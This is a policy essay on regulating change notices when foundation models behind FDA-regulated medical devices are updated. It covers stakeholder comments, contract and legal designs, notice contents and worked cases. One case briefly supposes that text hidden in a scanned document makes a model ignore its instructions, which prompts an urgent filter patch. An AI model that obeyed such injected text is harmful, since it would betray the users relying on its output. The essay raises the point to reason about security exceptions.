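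The American Hospital Association (AHA) filed its recommendations on 19 October, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). It had already raised the subject of changing models in AHA (2025), a letter of 1 December on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, which responded to an FDA request about measuring AI devices in use. AHA called model drift one of the problems that device rules had "not yet fully accounted for", and it asked for risk-based standards, aimed at device vendors and developers, for evaluating products after deployment. Drift can occur without any update, so the letter supports monitoring but only indirectly supports notice.

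The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. Requiring model providers to give notice would fit that description, but so would many other rules.

*ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* (Pennic, 2026) summarises a comment from ATA Action, a lobby group for telemedicine companies. The group called for manufacturers to be accountable and for wider use of predetermined change control plans. These proposals fit together well for changes that the manufacturer makes itself. For a hosted model, a plan works only if the manufacturer learns of a change early enough to follow the plan.

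*Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, the main American lobby group for device manufacturers, believed the FDA already had sufficient powers before and after sale. The American College of Radiology disagreed and wanted the agency to update its regulatory pathways. AdvaMed's view is easier to defend for changes made by the manufacturer than for changes made by a supplier, because the FDA's existing quality rules do not bind the supplier.

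The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) draws on feedback from its members, including model providers, device manufacturers and health systems. The Chamber wants regulatory expectations, including controls after sale, to rise in proportion to a device's risk. It opposes abrupt category lines because manufacturers may design products to fall on the less strictly regulated side. Since the Chamber's members would be on both sides of any dispute about notice, its comment is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google would accept.

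In comments that predate the 2026 paper, the National Health Council, a patients' group, asked the FDA to require audit trails that track model updates, and clear lines of responsibility among developers, clinicians and manufacturers. An audit trail would help an investigator link a run of missed letters to an update, but a manufacturer can log an update only if it knows about it.

### Four ways to secure notice

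Customers now have **voluntary commitments** from providers. A provider can publish one right away, and it covers every customer, however small. But the provider can also withdraw the commitment or fall short of it, as OpenAI did with its notice for GPT-4o. A voluntary commitment is probably enough for a tool that drafts appointment reminders.

Contract terms are easier to enforce. *Version (pinning) of the foundational model*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for financial companies, offers a useful example. It advises customers to require the supplier to number its versions, explain each one in release notes, announce new versions and retirements, and provide a separate environment for testing. The supplier should also let customers stay on the old version until they are ready to move, and keep the version in use unchanged until the move is complete. Customers should rehearse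 a rollback, audit which versions they run, and record the version with each output.

The FINOS terms are better than any of the five large vendors offers as standard. A bank that spends millions on a model may get them. The referral tool's maker probably won't, unless it buys through a hospital group or a cloud platform that negotiates for many customers. FINOS also sets no end date on the right to stay on an existing model, so a manufacturer with such a contract could keep hospitals on a worse model for years.

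**A clinical service tier** would be a separate product for medical customers, with fixed filters, direct notices and longer availability for each model. It would let the provider identify its clinical users, and their fees would cover the chips that run the old model. If keeping one model for another six months cost $300,000 and 100 manufacturers split the bill, each would pay $3,000, which is $60 per hospital for the referral tool. With only ten manufacturers, it would be $600 per hospital, still less than most hospitals would spend on sorting letters by hand for a few months.

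Some manufacturers won't buy a paid tier. They may well be the ones that skimp on monitoring, which would leave their patients with the least protection. Providers should therefore charge for extra time but give safety information to every customer free.

**A legal duty scaled to risk** would apply to providers that don't volunteer. It could be based on a scale in the FDA's discussion paper. As Lenz describes it, one axis measures whether the software only informs, directs an action, acts under a professional's supervision, or acts alone. The other measures how bad the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. Lenz compares this to the usual method of assessing device risk, which considers how likely and how severe a harm is.

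The provider can't place a tool on that scale, but the manufacturer can do it when it registers a clinical use. A graded duty might look like this:

| Use | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Any business tool that calls a named snapshot | An entry in a public, software-readable log on the day of the change | The provider's ordinary terms |
| A registered tool whose output a clinician reviews before acting | Also a direct notice 30 days before a planned change | 90 days with both versions |
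| A registered tool that directs or takes action, where a mistake could cause serious harm | The same | 180 days with both versions |

Ninety days' notice would cover the 84 days of work in the earlier timetable, and 180 days would be barely enough to cover a new FDA submission as well. The referral tool belongs in the last row if a booking clerk acts on its marks, and in the middle row if a consultant reads every letter. The manufacturer would pay for the overlap, which would discourage it from exaggerating the risk to get more time.

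This design has problems. A provider could avoid the stricter duties by forbidding medical use in its terms, and some manufacturers would then use the model anyway without disclosing it. Congress could impose the duty, but it is unclear whether the FDA could, since its paper leaves the question of legal authority open. The FDA already regulates manufacturers' purchasing, so it might partly achieve the same result by expecting makers of high-risk devices to use only suppliers that promise notice. Small manufacturers might then struggle to find a supplier, at least until a few providers saw that the promise helped them sell.

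A mixture of arrangements is probably best. The law should require the public log, which is cheap and useful to every customer. A paid clinical tier should provide the extra time, and the law should require overlap between the old and new versions only where a mistake could seriously injure someone. Contracts can cover needs specific to one tool.

### What a useful notice contains

A notice should help the manufacturer decide what to test and how quickly. It should start with the layers that changed, which can include the weights, prompts, filters and routing. Crowell & Moring add the user interface and the "orchestration logic" that coordinates the parts. Abraham and Bucknall add access to outside tools, the tokenizer that splits text into pieces, and the amount of computing a model may spend on an answer. Changes to the computing limit are easy to overlook, but if the provider halves it,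 the model may reason for less time about a difficult letter, even with the same weights and prompt.

Here is an invented notice, sent on 1 September, about a change to the March model:

| Part | A useful entry | Too vague to act on |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Weights move from a 16-bit to an 8-bit format. Hidden prompt, filters and routing do not change | "Performance improvements" |
| Where and when | All European servers, 1 December, 09:00 UTC | "Over the coming weeks" |
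| Known effects | Of 10,000 general questions, 212 newly wrong and 196 newly right. Labels in the wrong format rise from 1 to 4 per 1,000. No medical texts tested | "Quality is unchanged" |
| Test access | The 8-bit version is available today under a temporary name | "Available at launch" |
| Overlap | The 16-bit version stays available under a second name until 1 March | "For a limited time" |
| Rollback | Customers can return to it until then by changing the name in their requests | "Contact support" |

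This notice lists gains and losses as well as the average effect. Accuracy fell by only 0.16 percentage points, which chance could easily explain, but 408 answers changed. The manufacturer would learn from those changes that some of its own letters may be labelled differently. It would also see that the provider had tested no medical texts, and that the tool must handle more malformed labels.

A cloud platform that resells the model should pass on the provider's notice within a day. It should also send its own notice when it changes its filters, because whoever controls a part of the system is best placed to announce changes to it.

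Customers with test access also need permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. They cite reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in July 2025 under a clause about competing products, and that benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. But their proposal might exclude testers with a commercial motive, such as a company that sells a referral tool. A notice rule should therefore give customers an explicit right to test the model they are paying for.

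### Four cases

The designs perform quite differently depending on what changes and who is affected.

| Change | Voluntary promise | Contract | Clinical tier | Scaled legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent security patch | Provider may say nothing | Works if it allows emergency repairs | Same-day notice to known users | Same-day notice, reasons later |
| Lower numerical precision | Provider may regard it as internal | Works if it mentions precision | Old format stays until customers have tested | Notice and overlap |
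| Better model replaces weaker one | Notice of retirement, sometimes too short | May let customers stay too long | Customers pay for more time | Time depends on risk |
| Consumer chatbot | Release notes that few patients read | Patients cannot negotiate | Does not cover patients | Could require testing and publication |

Suppose a researcher discovers that text hidden in a scanned document can make the March model ignore its instructions, and the provider installs a stricter filter within hours. This urgent security patch should have no overlap period, because keeping the old filter available would leave the model open to the attack.

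Suppose the new filter also blocks 2% of ordinary referral letters, or 200 a week across the 50 hospitals, including about 20 urgent ones. If the tool sends blocked letters to a booking clerk, each hospital has four extra letters a week to sort. But if its software treats an empty reply as "routine", about 20 urgent letters a week are marked routine. With a same-day notice that mentions more blocked documents, the manufacturer would know to check how the tool handles them.

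If a contract required 30 days' notice of every change, a provider that found a security flaw would have to either break the contract or leave the flaw unfixed during the notice period. An emergency exception would solve this, but a provider could abuse it by calling any awkward change a security matter. The law could require the provider to explain within 14 days why the change was urgent, and to publish how often it had used the exception.

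A provider might reduce the March model's numerical precision, storing its weights in a coarser format to save money. The provider may believe that it is serving the same model, and perhaps that it has kept its promise about the weights, because it has only rounded them.

The provider can't assume that rounding is harmless, since one of the compressed models Kübler and colleagues tested was clearly worse than the original. The change also isn't urgent, so the provider has no good reason to make it without notice. A full overlap is reasonable and only delays the provider's savings.

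Abraham and Bucknall class a change in precision as a change to the model itself, but they leave precision off their list of components that always require a log entry. A provider could therefore lower the precision, stay under the thresholds for drift and ability, and log nothing. For clinical use, providers should always have to announce a change in precision.

**A better model replaces a weaker one.** The provider wants to retire the March model, and the June model misses fewer urgent letters. The manufacturer needs early access to the June model more than it needs the March model to stay available for a long time. If it gets access on the day of release, it can finish its tests in six weeks and start catching ten more urgent letters a week.

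The overlap protects hospitals if the tests go badly or a regulator is slow. If it ends before the June model is cleared, hospitals may have to sort letters by hand in the meantime. Pennic reports that ATA Action wants the FDA to compare an AI device with the care patients would realistically get without it, which in some places means waiting several months. By that standard, a regulator deciding whether to let hospitals use the June model early should compare it with a tired clerk sorting a backlog by hand, because the March model would no longer be available. This argument is reasonable for a model that has passed its tests, but it could also excuse almost any tool in a poor district, so it shouldn't replace the tests.

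Suppose a woman with chest pain asks a general-purpose consumer chatbot whether to go to hospital. She is using the provider's model without a device manufacturer in between, and nobody has validated the chatbot for her question, so the first premise of the argument for notice doesn't hold. Emailing her that the model has changed wouldn't help, because she has no test letters and no earlier version to return to.

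The provider is the only company that could notice a problem, because it sees far more cases than any clinic. Suppose a million people a week ask a chatbot whether their symptoms need emergency care, and 20,000 of them do need it. If an update raises the share of those 20,000 whom the chatbot tells to wait from 5% to 6%, 200 more people each week get dangerous advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, a provider would need about 8,000 emergency cases for each version, or fewer if it tested both versions on the same cases. A large AI company could run that test, but a family doctor could not.

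An update can also make a model send more people to hospital unnecessarily, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out that this does harm too. The Chamber also says a tool isn't riskier merely because its user is a patient, and distinguishes software that suggests a topic to discuss at a later appointment from software that recommends an immediate change of medication. A general chatbot may do both in one conversation, so its provider can't claim the lower risk of the first for the whole product.

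Chatbot providers should have a duty to test each new version before release and publish a dated record of what changed, including how the new version handles emergencies. Hospitals, researchers and journalists would read it even if patients didn't. Current practice is far from this. Of the seven companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that have both a chatbot and a developer service, only Mistral records chatbot updates in the changelog that developers read. A chatbot could also save the model's version with each conversation, so that if a patient shows a doctor a conversation in which it told her to stay at home, the doctor can report which version gave that advice.
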